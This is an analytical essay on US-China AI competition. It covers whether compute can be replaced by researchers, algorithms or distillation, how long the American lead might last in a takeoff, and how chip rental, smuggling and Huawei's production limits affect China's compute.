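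In a takeoff, installed chips might also be what the political scientist Stephen Van Evera called a cumulative resource, one that helps its owner protect or acquire other resources. Ding and Dafoe treat this quality as part of an asset's importance, because most assets are cumulative to some extent. Chips would be unusually cumulative in a fast takeoff, because they would run AI that designs better chips or earns the money to buy them.

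In 2020 they considered the infrastructure kind the most central to AI itself and expected AI to take decades to spread effectively through the economy. If that is right, a country gains most by using AI widely, as David Manheim argued about oil, and a head start of a few months in chips matters little. The case for holding chips depends on takeoff being much faster than this decades-long spread.

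The kinds can also conflict. American firms had about half of the world market for chipmaking equipment when Ding and Dafoe wrote. Refusing to sell it to China exploits China's dependency, but may also shift sales to competitors in Europe and Japan and weaken the Americans' cumulative advantage.

### Dramatic cases, few cases and other causes

Historians write about shortages that caused a crisis, so the ten cases are not a fair sample and probably overstate the importance of new production relative to existing stocks. A short war ends before factories can affect the outcome, and people rarely remember it as a struggle over an input. Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940, for example, and both sides fought mostly with weapons they already had.

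The sample also leaves out dependencies that never became crises. In 1986 the US government treated machine tools as strategic and persuaded Japan and other countries to limit their exports. Ding and Dafoe think this was largely a mistake, because many machine tools were standard products and new suppliers were appearing in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain. The limits held those suppliers back. Japan's economic troubles later removed the long-term danger anyway.

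Another of their examples is a peacetime shortage that nearly became a crisis. In 1988 the American company Avtex, the only maker of a rayon fibre that the United States needed for missiles and rockets, announced that it was closing. As in the wartime cases, the existing stock would have run out before a replacement was ready, because approving another source or adapting another fibre would have taken too long. The government and the aerospace industry negotiated a deal to keep the company open.

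Ten cases are also too few for a statistical test, and five of them come from the Second World War. The United States was on the winning side of all five and led in oil, shipbuilding and industry generally, so anything it had plenty of can look decisive. The cases cannot independently test the rule about replacement times, because the rule was drawn from them.

Other causes contributed to the outcome in every case. At Midway the Americans had broken Japanese codes, and none of the Japanese ships had radar. Cox adds that Japanese crews fuelled aircraft inside enclosed hangars, where explosions did terrible damage, and that only a small specialist group on each ship knew how to fight fires. Wawro insists that hard fighting, not material superiority, decided the war, even though his own figures show that in 1943 the United States had 22 carriers under construction and Japan had three.

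*Was There Something Unique to the Japanese That Lost Them the Battle* (Levy 2014) warns against inferring the causes of victory from past battles, but allows that they are obvious when the difference in strength is extreme. The difference was extreme in 1944, when the United States had thirteen large carriers to Japan's three, but not at Midway, where Japan had four to the United States' three. The American lead over China in total compute, about seven to one, is closer to the 1944 case. Between the largest American developer and a merged Chinese project, the ratio may be only between two to one and four to one, which leaves more room for skill, secrecy and luck to affect the outcome.

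## Whether better algorithms, AI researchers and copied models can replace compute

In the historical cases, a country that lacked a material could usually develop a substitute without it. BASF's chemists did not need Chilean saltpetre to learn to make ammonia from air. But copying a finished product still required the material to make it. The Soviet Union stole the design of the Nagasaki bomb and still had to find uranium to build its own.

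Neither assumption holds for AI. Developers find better algorithms by running experiments on chips, and as AI systems take over the research, those systems need chips too. That makes compute harder to replace than saltpetre was. But a trained model is a file that can be copied, and a rival can learn much of what it does by sending it questions. A lead in AI is therefore easier to lose to copying than a lead in plutonium.

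### Research as a mix of compute and labour

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well researchers can replace compute. They combine research compute, *K*, and research labour, *L*, into a single quantity, research effort:

*F* = [γ*K*^*r* + (1 − γ)*L*^*r*]^(1/*r*), with *r* = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute. When σ equals 1, the formula becomes *K*^γ × *L*^(1 − γ). Doubling both inputs doubles research effort for any value of σ.

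A second equation turns effort into progress. If *A* is the quality of a developer's algorithms, then

rate of change of *A* = θ × *A*^φ × *F*^λ

The constant θ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for the effort wasted when many researchers work at the same time. The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect new ones. Each further percentage improvement is easier to find than the last if φ is above 1, and harder if it is below 1.

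Suppose a laboratory starts with one unit of compute and one of labour, weighted equally, so that its research effort is 1. The table shows how much σ affects its effort when it increases only one of these inputs.

| Elasticity σ | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | Effort with 7 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 32 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 266 | 3.3 |

The laboratory can increase its effort without limit by hiring if the elasticity is 2, but with an elasticity of 0.5 it cannot double its effort however many researchers it hires, because it has too few chips to test their ideas.

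If an AI system can do everything a human researcher does, research labour is the number of human researchers plus the number of AI copies the developer can run. Better algorithms let the same chips run more copies, which in turn find better algorithms, and this feedback loop drives a software-only takeoff.

If σ is below 1, the feedback loop is limited by a ceiling on research effort. Progress can then explode only if φ is above 1, but that would mean human researchers alone could set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, progress explodes when the sum of φ and λ exceeds 1. Earlier research found that the sum could be that high, though the evidence was mixed.

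### Two estimates from the same laboratories

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, which measures how easily compute and labour replace each other, from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their data had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They reasoned that a company keeping its costs down will use more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages, and that the increase will be larger the more easily compute can replace labour.

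Their first estimate of σ was 2.58. At that value, a 10% rise in wages relative to the price of compute goes with about 28% more compute per employee, so compute and labour are good substitutes.

The calculation leaves out the growth of the models themselves. An idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers need bigger tests as the best models get bigger. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version using the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run as the input. They calculated this number by dividing the company's research compute by the compute it used to train its models. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless the company also runs more large experiments.

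The two results differ because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while large experiments became more expensive. The companies bought far more compute per employee, as one would expect if compute and labor were substitutes. But models grew faster than compute got cheaper, so the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they had no good replacement for those experiments.

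The data are too weak to settle the matter. Nobody outside the companies knows how much compute they spent on research, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI's research compute in 2024 was a third of its training compute and applied that ratio to every company and year. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI in 2024 are close to the opposite, with final training runs using only about a tenth of the compute for research and development. Using the wrong ratio doesn't affect the estimates if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed, both estimates could be wrong. The lower one could be badly wrong, because using a fixed ratio amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed.

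The effect of adjusting for model size counts against the higher estimate. If raw compute were the right input, the adjustment should have made no difference, but it changed the answer completely. This is only a weak reason to lean towards a low elasticity, because all the observations come from years when AI systems did little of the research.

The case for holding chips requires that compute be hard to replace and that takeoff finish on the chips already installed. A low elasticity of substitution between compute and labour (σ) supports the first condition but undermines the second, because a software-only takeoff is plausible only if labour can replace compute fairly easily. If σ is close to zero, the leader's AI researchers soon run out of chips for their experiments, and progress stalls until new ones arrive. Existing factories, and whoever has a claim on their output, would then matter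 more than the initial stock of chips.

### Talent against compute

The AI Futures Project reached an intermediate result with a different model. It estimated that if AI systems increased the supply of research talent 1,000-fold, and each new researcher was as good as the best humans, progress would become only 25 times as fast because everyone would be waiting for chips. That is slightly less than the result for an elasticity of 1 in the table above.

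The group used this estimate to argue that Chinese talent cannot make up for American compute. China has four times the population of the United States and awards twice as many doctorates in science and engineering, but American laboratories recruit from the whole world. The group thought that even two to four times the talent would give China almost no advantage. It pointed out that OpenAI spent six times as much on compute as on staff.

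This probably understates how much talent matters before takeoff. If a 1,000-fold increase in talent makes research 25 times faster, and every doubling helps equally, then each doubling speeds up research by 38%, and four times the talent would nearly double the pace. But a country's advantage in human researchers would fade during takeoff as AI systems do more of the work.

Additional compute also brings diminishing returns. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) assumes that the pace of research grows with the square root of compute, so four times the compute doubles the pace. Gan chose the square root for an illustrative model and did not estimate it from data. On that assumption, a sevenfold lead in compute, roughly the American lead over China in Epoch AI's national figures, would make research about 2.6 times as fast.

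Gan's formula for the length of takeoff can convert such ratios into months. In the table, the leader's takeoff lasts 18 months, and its rival starts on the same day with an equally good model. Both double their compute every six months, and neither copies the other.

| Leader's compute, as a multiple of its rival's | Leader's speed, as a multiple | Rival finishes after | Leader's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
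| 2 | 1.4 | 22 months | 4 months |
| 4 | 2 | 27 months | 9 months |
| 7 | 2.6 | 31 months | 13 months |
| 16 | 4 | 37 months | 19 months |

A rival that started with a seventh of the leader's compute would need about 84 months if it never added a chip, but it needs only 31 because its stock of chips keeps growing. The largest American project may have only two to four times the compute of a merged Chinese one, which on these assumptions gives it an advantage of four to nine months.

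### When chips supply the researchers

Germany could replace imported saltpetre in the First World War partly because it had good chemists, and the blockade did not reduce their number. In a takeoff, the researchers are AIs that run on chips, so a country short of chips is also short of researchers.

Suppose the leader has seven times as many chips as its rival, and both divide them in the same way between running AI researchers and running experiments. The leader then has seven times as many of both. Since research effort grows in proportion when both inputs grow together, the leader has seven times its rival's research effort whether the elasticity σ is 0.5 or 2. The elasticity still affects how fast both sides advance.

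A lead in research effort yields a smaller lead in speed when researchers duplicate one another's work. If speed grows with the square root of effort (λ = 0.5), seven times the effort gives about 2.6 times the speed. The rival can still hire people, but if its AI systems do a thousand times as much work as its human researchers, doubling the human staff adds only about 0.1% to its total labour.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, calls algorithmic improvements "both a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it". This fairly describes how laboratories discover algorithms. But once someone has discovered an algorithm, a rival that learns of it can get the same result with fewer chips and without repeating the failed experiments.

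### Three ways to keep up with a tenth of the compute

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers whether a laboratory that is so heavily outspent can stay competitive by inventing better methods, imitating its rivals' methods or training on their models' output. Each approach helps only if it benefits the poorer laboratory more than the richer one, because the richer one keeps its compute advantage when both can use the same method.

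Epoch AI thinks richer laboratories are, if anything, likely to invent more. Most of the compute at AI companies goes on experiments, so richer laboratories can test more ideas. They also pay better. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Google developed the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI developed the first reasoning models. Scarcity does encourage invention too. DeepSeek, for instance, developed Multi-head Latent Attention, a well-known way of making models more efficient. A laboratory with small training runs can also try untested methods more freely, because it loses less when they fail.

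Imitation can be quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several laboratories produced their own within months, some with several times less training compute. But even a perfect imitator needs perhaps three months for a new training run, during which the leader continues to advance, and leaders can also learn from their rivals' papers. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so imitation has evidently not removed their need for research compute.

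Epoch AI considers distillation, training a model on the output of a stronger one, the most promising of these options. It guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap in compute severalfold but does not close it. It concludes that laboratories with a tenth of the compute probably cannot compete at the frontier, though a major breakthrough in algorithms could change that. Only inventing something new could put them ahead, since the other methods copy what others already have.

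### What distillation saves

Distillation works because finding a good solution takes much more compute than learning from one. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times and learns from the attempts that succeed, while a model trained by distillation starts from another model's successful answers. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American developers now use more than half their compute for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from 5% in early 2024.

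DeepSeek tested this by training smaller models on the output of its own reasoning model, R1. The table, based on Epoch AI's figures, lists each model's size (the number of parameters it uses at a time) and its scores on a mathematics test and on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

| Model | Parameters in use | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
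| Large student | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Medium student | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Small student | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The medium-sized student model almost matched its teacher in mathematics with a fifth of the parameters, but it scored nearly a third lower in science. Distilled models can look better on popular tests than in general use, so how much compute distillation saves depends heavily on which skills one counts.

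A developer that distils a stronger model can use it for more than sample answers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes Chinese developers having American models write out their reasoning, clean training data and grade the work of a model in training. All of this runs on American chips, so the developer is using some of the leader's compute. A country importing oil in wartime could not use its enemy's supply in this way.

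The known campaigns to copy models are large. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used over 24,000 accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, according to Senate testimony by Toner (2026). One estimate puts the output at 150 to 400 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process. Even a third of this is 8 to 21 times the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used for one stage of R1's training, though not orders of magnitude more, as CNAS says. In September, Anthropic said that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months.

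These volumes do not show how much the copied data helped. CNAS points out that a proper test would require training a Chinese frontier model with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. CNAS reasonably infers that the companies would not make such an effort without a benefit, but the effort only shows that they expected some benefit.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports an estimate by the think tank IFP that distillation shortens the American lead over China in AI by about 6.5 months. IFP reasons that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting chips that the Chinese companies rent abroad. Judging by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, this should put the Americans about 13 months ahead without distillation.

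A sixteenfold increase in compute is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about 3.25 months, and 6.5 months is worth two doublings, or four times the compute. That fits Epoch AI's guess that distillation narrows the gap several times over. But both estimates rely on DeepSeek's experiments with R1, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

By IFP's figures, distillation cuts the American lead from 13 months to 6.5, which is about the lead that analysts measure. That leaves little room for other factors, yet Chinese developers also benefit from published research, leaked ideas and training data that gets cheaper after a few months. If these also shorten the lead, then either distillation shortens it by less than 6.5 months or the lead without any copying would be more than 13 months. ChinaTalk favors the second explanation.

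Several researchers think Americans exaggerate the effect of distillation. Beren's *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that output from frontier models gives a new model a very good start in reasoning, but denies that distillation is the main source of Chinese progress. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who made the token estimate, judges the impact of the disclosed campaigns to be very mixed. He notes that developers often spend many tokens processing existing data to get a few good ones, so the totals overstate how much training data they gained. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) adds that a model's answers do not reveal its architecture or how to run it efficiently, the areas where Chinese developers have been most original.

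Even if these objections are correct, a developer could cut its compute needs to about a quarter, but it would still have to do most of the work itself, including its own reinforcement learning.

### Open weights and theft

A developer that publishes its model weights lets everyone else use the model without paying to train it. In March 2026 the American company behind the coding tool Cursor released a model called Composer 2. Users soon discovered that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Training Kimi K2.5 accounted for about a quarter of the total compute that went into Composer 2.

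Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, so they help third countries, American start-ups and other Chinese laboratories more than they help China catch up with the American leaders, which keep their best weights private. Once one Chinese laboratory distils an American model and publishes the result, the others can learn from it freely.

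Developers can stop publishing at any time. Alibaba has recently shown signs of preferring closed releases, and Meta has wavered between open and closed ones. In Gan's model, no laboratory can get ahead if they all publish every discovery immediately, so a developer that wants to keep its lead in a takeoff would presumably publish nothing.

The AI Futures Project thinks algorithmic secrets leak constantly, through published papers, conversations with the models and staff who change employers. It doubts governments can stop this without slowing their own research, because many researchers would leave if they had to work on an isolated military base without their phones. In its scenario, China also steals the weights of finished models from American companies but never quite catches up.

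A project that steals the leader's model but has only a seventh of the leader's chips can run only about a seventh as many copies, so the leader starts pulling ahead again right away. The table of finishing times already covers a theft on the first day of takeoff, because both sides in it start with equally good models. The leader, with seven times the compute, still finishes 13 months earlier.

Stealing the leader's AI model later helps a rival much more. In Gan's model, the leader needs about 15 months to get halfway through takeoff and only three months for the rest. A rival that stole the AI model at the halfway point would finish about four months behind the leader. Securing a laboratory's weights therefore matters most near the end of takeoff, when a rival has the least time to fall behind again.

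### The gap in months

Chinese models were about six to seven months behind American ones in late 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Epoch AI found a gap of that size between the Chinese model GLM 5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In December, 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* put the gap at six and a half months across dozens of tests.

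The gap between Chinese and American models has shown no clear trend. Epoch AI calculated that it has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, the UK's AI Security Institute thought that Chinese open-weight models lagged by six to ten months for most of 2025 and by four to seven months by July 2026. Tom's Hardware expects the gap to grow to as much as nine months, because the United States has restricted chip rentals and American developers have made distillation harder.

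The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), by contrast, cites a Bloomberg Intelligence report that the best Chinese model scored only 3% below the best American one on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles. A gap in scores doesn't measure how far behind a model is in time, and it can shrink simply because a test has become too easy to separate the best models. Another index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, gave the leading American model 65 points and the leading Chinese model 47.

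Estimates of an AI lead in months usually measure how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 calls this the backward-looking gap. It can differ from the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, which has to be forecast and depends on how much compute the follower will have. The measured gap also jumps whenever either side releases a model, which companies do every few months.

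A seven-month lead would matter far more in a takeoff than it does now. On Gan's assumptions, a rival following exactly the same path seven months behind the leader would be only about a quarter of the way through takeoff when the leader finished.

### If the leaders keep their best models

Outsiders can distill a model only if they can use it. ChinaTalk notes that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models internal for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. It therefore adds about two months to its estimate of the American lead.

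Waiting longer to release new models would hurt the developers who copy them. If distillation and similar techniques save Chinese developers six months, and American companies hold each new model back six months longer, Chinese developers lose about six months' worth of new material to copy. ChinaTalk therefore expects the real gap between the best American and Chinese models to stay about the same or even widen, although the gap between public models would appear to shrink.

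American developers have also made their public models harder to copy. They hide the models' full reasoning and look for customers who seem to be collecting training data. Anthropic says early evidence suggests these measures have cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, but it expects distillers to find ways around them. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through accounts abroad. Hiding the reasoning also does little to protect coding skills, because customers have to see the code and the steps a model takes, and can run tests to check whether they work.

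Normally, a company that withholds its best model gives up the revenue from selling it. Anthropic might lose 5% to 7% of its revenue from the recent defences alone, Hindustan Times reports. During a takeoff, withholding the model would make more sense because it would be worth most doing research inside the company. A developer with enough cash to pay for its chips for 18 months could stop selling its newest models altogether. Its rivals would keep whatever they had learned from the last public version, but would then depend on theft, leaks and their own compute.

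Copying is therefore most useful before takeoff. It can let a rival enter takeoff a few months behind the leader instead of a year, but if the leader then stops releasing models, the rival has to close most of the remaining gap with its own chips.

Some Chinese developers already worry about depending on American models. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told its AI division not to distil outside models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he may have wanted to avoid trouble with the White House, but Chinese media also reported that he thought copying Claude could close the gap without producing a real advantage. ByteDance is among the Chinese companies with the most money for their own research, so smaller laboratories may find this policy harder to follow.

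### Anthropic's 12 to 24 months

Anthropic argues in a policy paper that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. To do so, it would have to stop chip smuggling, end Chinese companies' access to American chips in foreign data centres, tighten controls on chipmaking machines and curb distillation.

IFP's estimates support the lower end of that range. A sixteenfold compute advantage with no distillation gives a lead of 13 months. The paper cites a study in which stricter controls leave the United States with about 11 times China's compute. At 3.25 months per doubling, that gives a lead of about 11 months. A 24-month lead would take more than seven doublings, or about 170 times China's compute.

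Anthropic's answer is that the advantage compounds as AI systems do more of the research. The calculation based on Gan's model gives this some support, since a sixteenfold lead produces a 19-month margin by the end of takeoff. But that result assumes a particular return to compute and no copying. The upper end of Anthropic's range is therefore a forecast about takeoff that the past record of compute and capabilities cannot confirm.

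Anthropic would also profit from the policies it recommends. Chinese developers sell cheaper models and give many away, and rules against distillation would protect Anthropic from competitors that train models on its products' outputs. In its critique, Fudan University accuses American companies of asking the state to defend their investments, and notes that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books it had used for training. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) points out that Anthropic published its paper during President Trump's visit to China. He wants policymakers to find out how much distillation contributes before they restrict it.

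Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to give more weight to estimates from outside the company. Its own estimate could still be right, and it has given up some revenue to make distillation harder. The outside estimates support a lead of about a year without distillation and about six months with it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants democracies to have as large a lead as possible so that they can slow down and make AI safer without falling behind. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington with similar views how far ahead the United States would have to be before it slowed down, and none of them had a clear answer.

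## How a country denied chips can rent, smuggle or make them

In earlier wars and embargoes, a country that already knew how to make a substitute could usually produce it in quantity within one to three years. China has had four years to replace American AI chips. In October 2022 the United States banned exports to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 model. Chinese companies have since rented American chips in other countries, bought smuggled ones and turned to Huawei for others, but China still has far less compute than the United States.

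### Renting chips abroad

For several years Chinese companies could not buy the best American chips but could apparently rent them. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. It did not say whether the ban covered a Malaysian data centre that kept the chips and sold computing time to Chinese customers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that selling computing capacity fell outside export controls, because the provider ships nothing to the user. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's biggest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

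The best-known case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and late 2025. American officials investigated it for supplying compute to Chinese customers. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations on the Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis of American controls, cites reports that the department had delayed the listing for months.

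Estimates of the rented share of China's compute range from a fifth to two-fifths because little is known about which Chinese companies rent which chips, or how many. ChinaTalk argued that the US government could not know this either unless data centres had to identify their customers. The rule that BIS issued in November 2026 requires them to identify each customer and anyone who owns it indirectly. Malaysia's trade minister also said that month that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

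The rule sets its licence threshold at about 760 H100s' worth of compute and counts sites that share work over a network as one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that operators who already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts people see.

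BIS now says its 2023 rule had already made these rentals illegal, which surprised many lawyers. WilmerHale notes that BIS had earlier asked Congress for a law giving it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that power. Congress has not passed the law, so a court might strike down this part of the rule.

A company that rents chips depends on the owner, who can cut off its access in minutes. Oil is different, because a country can burn what it has already received whatever the seller later decides. Japan went to war in 1941 with a reserve it had bought largely from the United States. The US government can also put pressure on the owner of rented chips long after the chips have left the United States. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), chips already installed abroad can come under the new rule if the data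 centre starts renting them to Chinese customers.

A Chinese company that lost access to rented chips would keep the weights of the models it had already trained, so the loss would mainly set back its next model.

The American threat also depends on the operator wanting more chips. If takeoff lasted only a few months, an operator might decide that one tenant's very high rent was worth more than next year's chip deliveries. Few operators would probably accept such a tenant, because they would still risk legal penalties and trouble with their own governments, but Washington would have less influence over them than in ordinary times.

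### Smuggling

Nobody abroad can switch off a smuggled chip once it is running in China. Epoch AI's researchers estimate that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled there by the end of 2025. *Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026) explains how they estimated the trade twice, once from the chips that disappeared outside China and once from the market inside it.

For the chips that disappeared, they added up indictments and press investigations covering about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of that:

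- American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, about 141,000 H100-equivalents, to a company that sent many of them on to China.
- Megaspeed had about 50,000 fewer processors in its data centres than it had imported, a gap of about 111,000 H100-equivalents.

Courts have not yet ruled on most of these allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. The researchers reduced the total to allow for this, then raised it because they assumed that only about a quarter of smuggling is discovered. This gave a middle estimate of 530,000.

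For the market inside China, the researchers multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each one handled. Reporters had found dozens of sellers, and the researchers assumed there were between 38 and 150 in 2024, each handling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year. This gave an estimate of 700,000 chips. Combining the two methods gave the middle estimate of 660,000.

The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. The researchers based their detection rate partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not resemble chip smuggling. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk had earlier reached a reasonably close estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents, but both studies built on the same 2024 model, so their agreement is only weak evidence that either estimate is right.

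Epoch AI says the documented smuggling cases equal about a quarter of the compute that China had imported legally or made itself, which implies that those two sources supplied about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Smuggled chips would then make up a fifth of China's total compute at the low end of the range of smuggling estimates, about a third in the middle and almost three-fifths at the high end.

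Smugglers can charge one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which a company with no other way to get the best chips may well pay. The bigger problem is volume, since smuggled chips make up only about 3% of the world's AI compute by the middle estimate. Two years of large-scale smuggling gave China roughly as much compute as xAI alone had at the end of 2025.

### What limits Chinese chipmaking

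Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, and the Chinese company SMIC makes most of them. Without EUV machines, SMIC has to print the finest features by exposing the same layer several times, which slows production and creates more chances for error. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's densest process in mass production fits 113 million transistors, the switches that do a chip's arithmetic, into a square millimetre. TSMC fits 224 million into the same area for Nvidia's newest chips. Both companies are improving, and Epoch AI expects TSMC's chips to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030.

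SMIC also has to throw away more of what it makes. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, reported that fewer than half of SMIC's chips worked, compared with 90% of TSMC's on a similar process. Large chips suffer most. If defects are spread evenly, the chance that a piece of silicon has none falls exponentially with its area:

share that works = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

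In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of phone chips measuring 137 mm² work. At the same defect rate, only 12% of pieces measuring 800 mm² would work. Huawei's 2025 AI chip had two pieces of about 665 mm², and its 2026 chip has two of about 400 mm². By the same formula, that change would raise the share of pieces that work from 18% to 35%, but the smaller pieces have less room for transistors.

High-bandwidth memory is currently the tightest limit on China's production of AI chips. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign memory before American controls took effect at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only begun to produce high-bandwidth memory in quantity. Of the 1.5 million AI chips that Huawei may make in 2026, about 240,000 would have Chinese high-bandwidth memory and about 510,000 would have stockpiled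 or smuggled foreign memory. The other 750,000 would have slower memory, which suits fewer tasks.

| Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.6 | 3.9 |

Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the end of Epoch AI's range most favourable to Huawei. Other Chinese companies make AI chips too, but Huawei is the largest.

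Huawei's position could get worse once the foreign memory runs out. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, when Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents and Nvidia nearly 100 million. Chinese memory production should grow quickly, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory would grow from 2.7-fold to 9-fold, so its total advantage would fall only from about 200-fold to 100-fold.

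Huawei could smuggle memory instead of finished chips. Epoch AI calculated that even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much memory as Chinese factories could supply in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025), Chris McGuire reached a similar result. He assumed that Huawei would make far more chips than most analysts expected, and still put its output at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. McGuire supports the controls, but his assumptions favoured Huawei. He also points out that TSMC breached the controls by making nearly three million pieces of silicon for Huawei's AI chips in 2023 and 2024. Huawei's earlier output therefore overstates what Chinese factories can do alone.

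### Using Chinese chips

Developers also get less out of Huawei's chips than the specifications suggest, because Huawei's software is newer and less reliable than Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. According to TechNode (2026), DeepSeek now plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, but only to run models for users. That is half the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and they would provide only about 80,000 H100-equivalents.

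Huawei's own data centre at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, has about the same computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it has 81,000 H100-equivalents, uses 170 megawatts for its computing equipment and cost $6.4 billion. It projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents and 351 megawatts by early 2028. Anthropic probably had more than a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so Horinger would still be small for a leading developer.

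Weaker chips are less of a handicap for running models than for training them. The speed of running a model often depends on how fast the chip can read data from memory, and Huawei's 950DT may offer as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300. The B300 offers about 3.4 times as much arithmetic speed per dollar, which matters more for training. Both comparisons assume the Huawei chip costs $20,000, because no reliable price is available.

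### More chips and cheaper electricity

Huawei's strategy is to connect large numbers of weaker chips. Its next system links 8,192 of them, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. This can work in principle, but Huawei's 950DT chip has only about half the computing power of an H100. To match the 23 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia is making in 2026, Huawei would need about 46 million 950DTs, roughly thirty times as many chips as it is making. Communication between so many chips would also waste some of their computing power.

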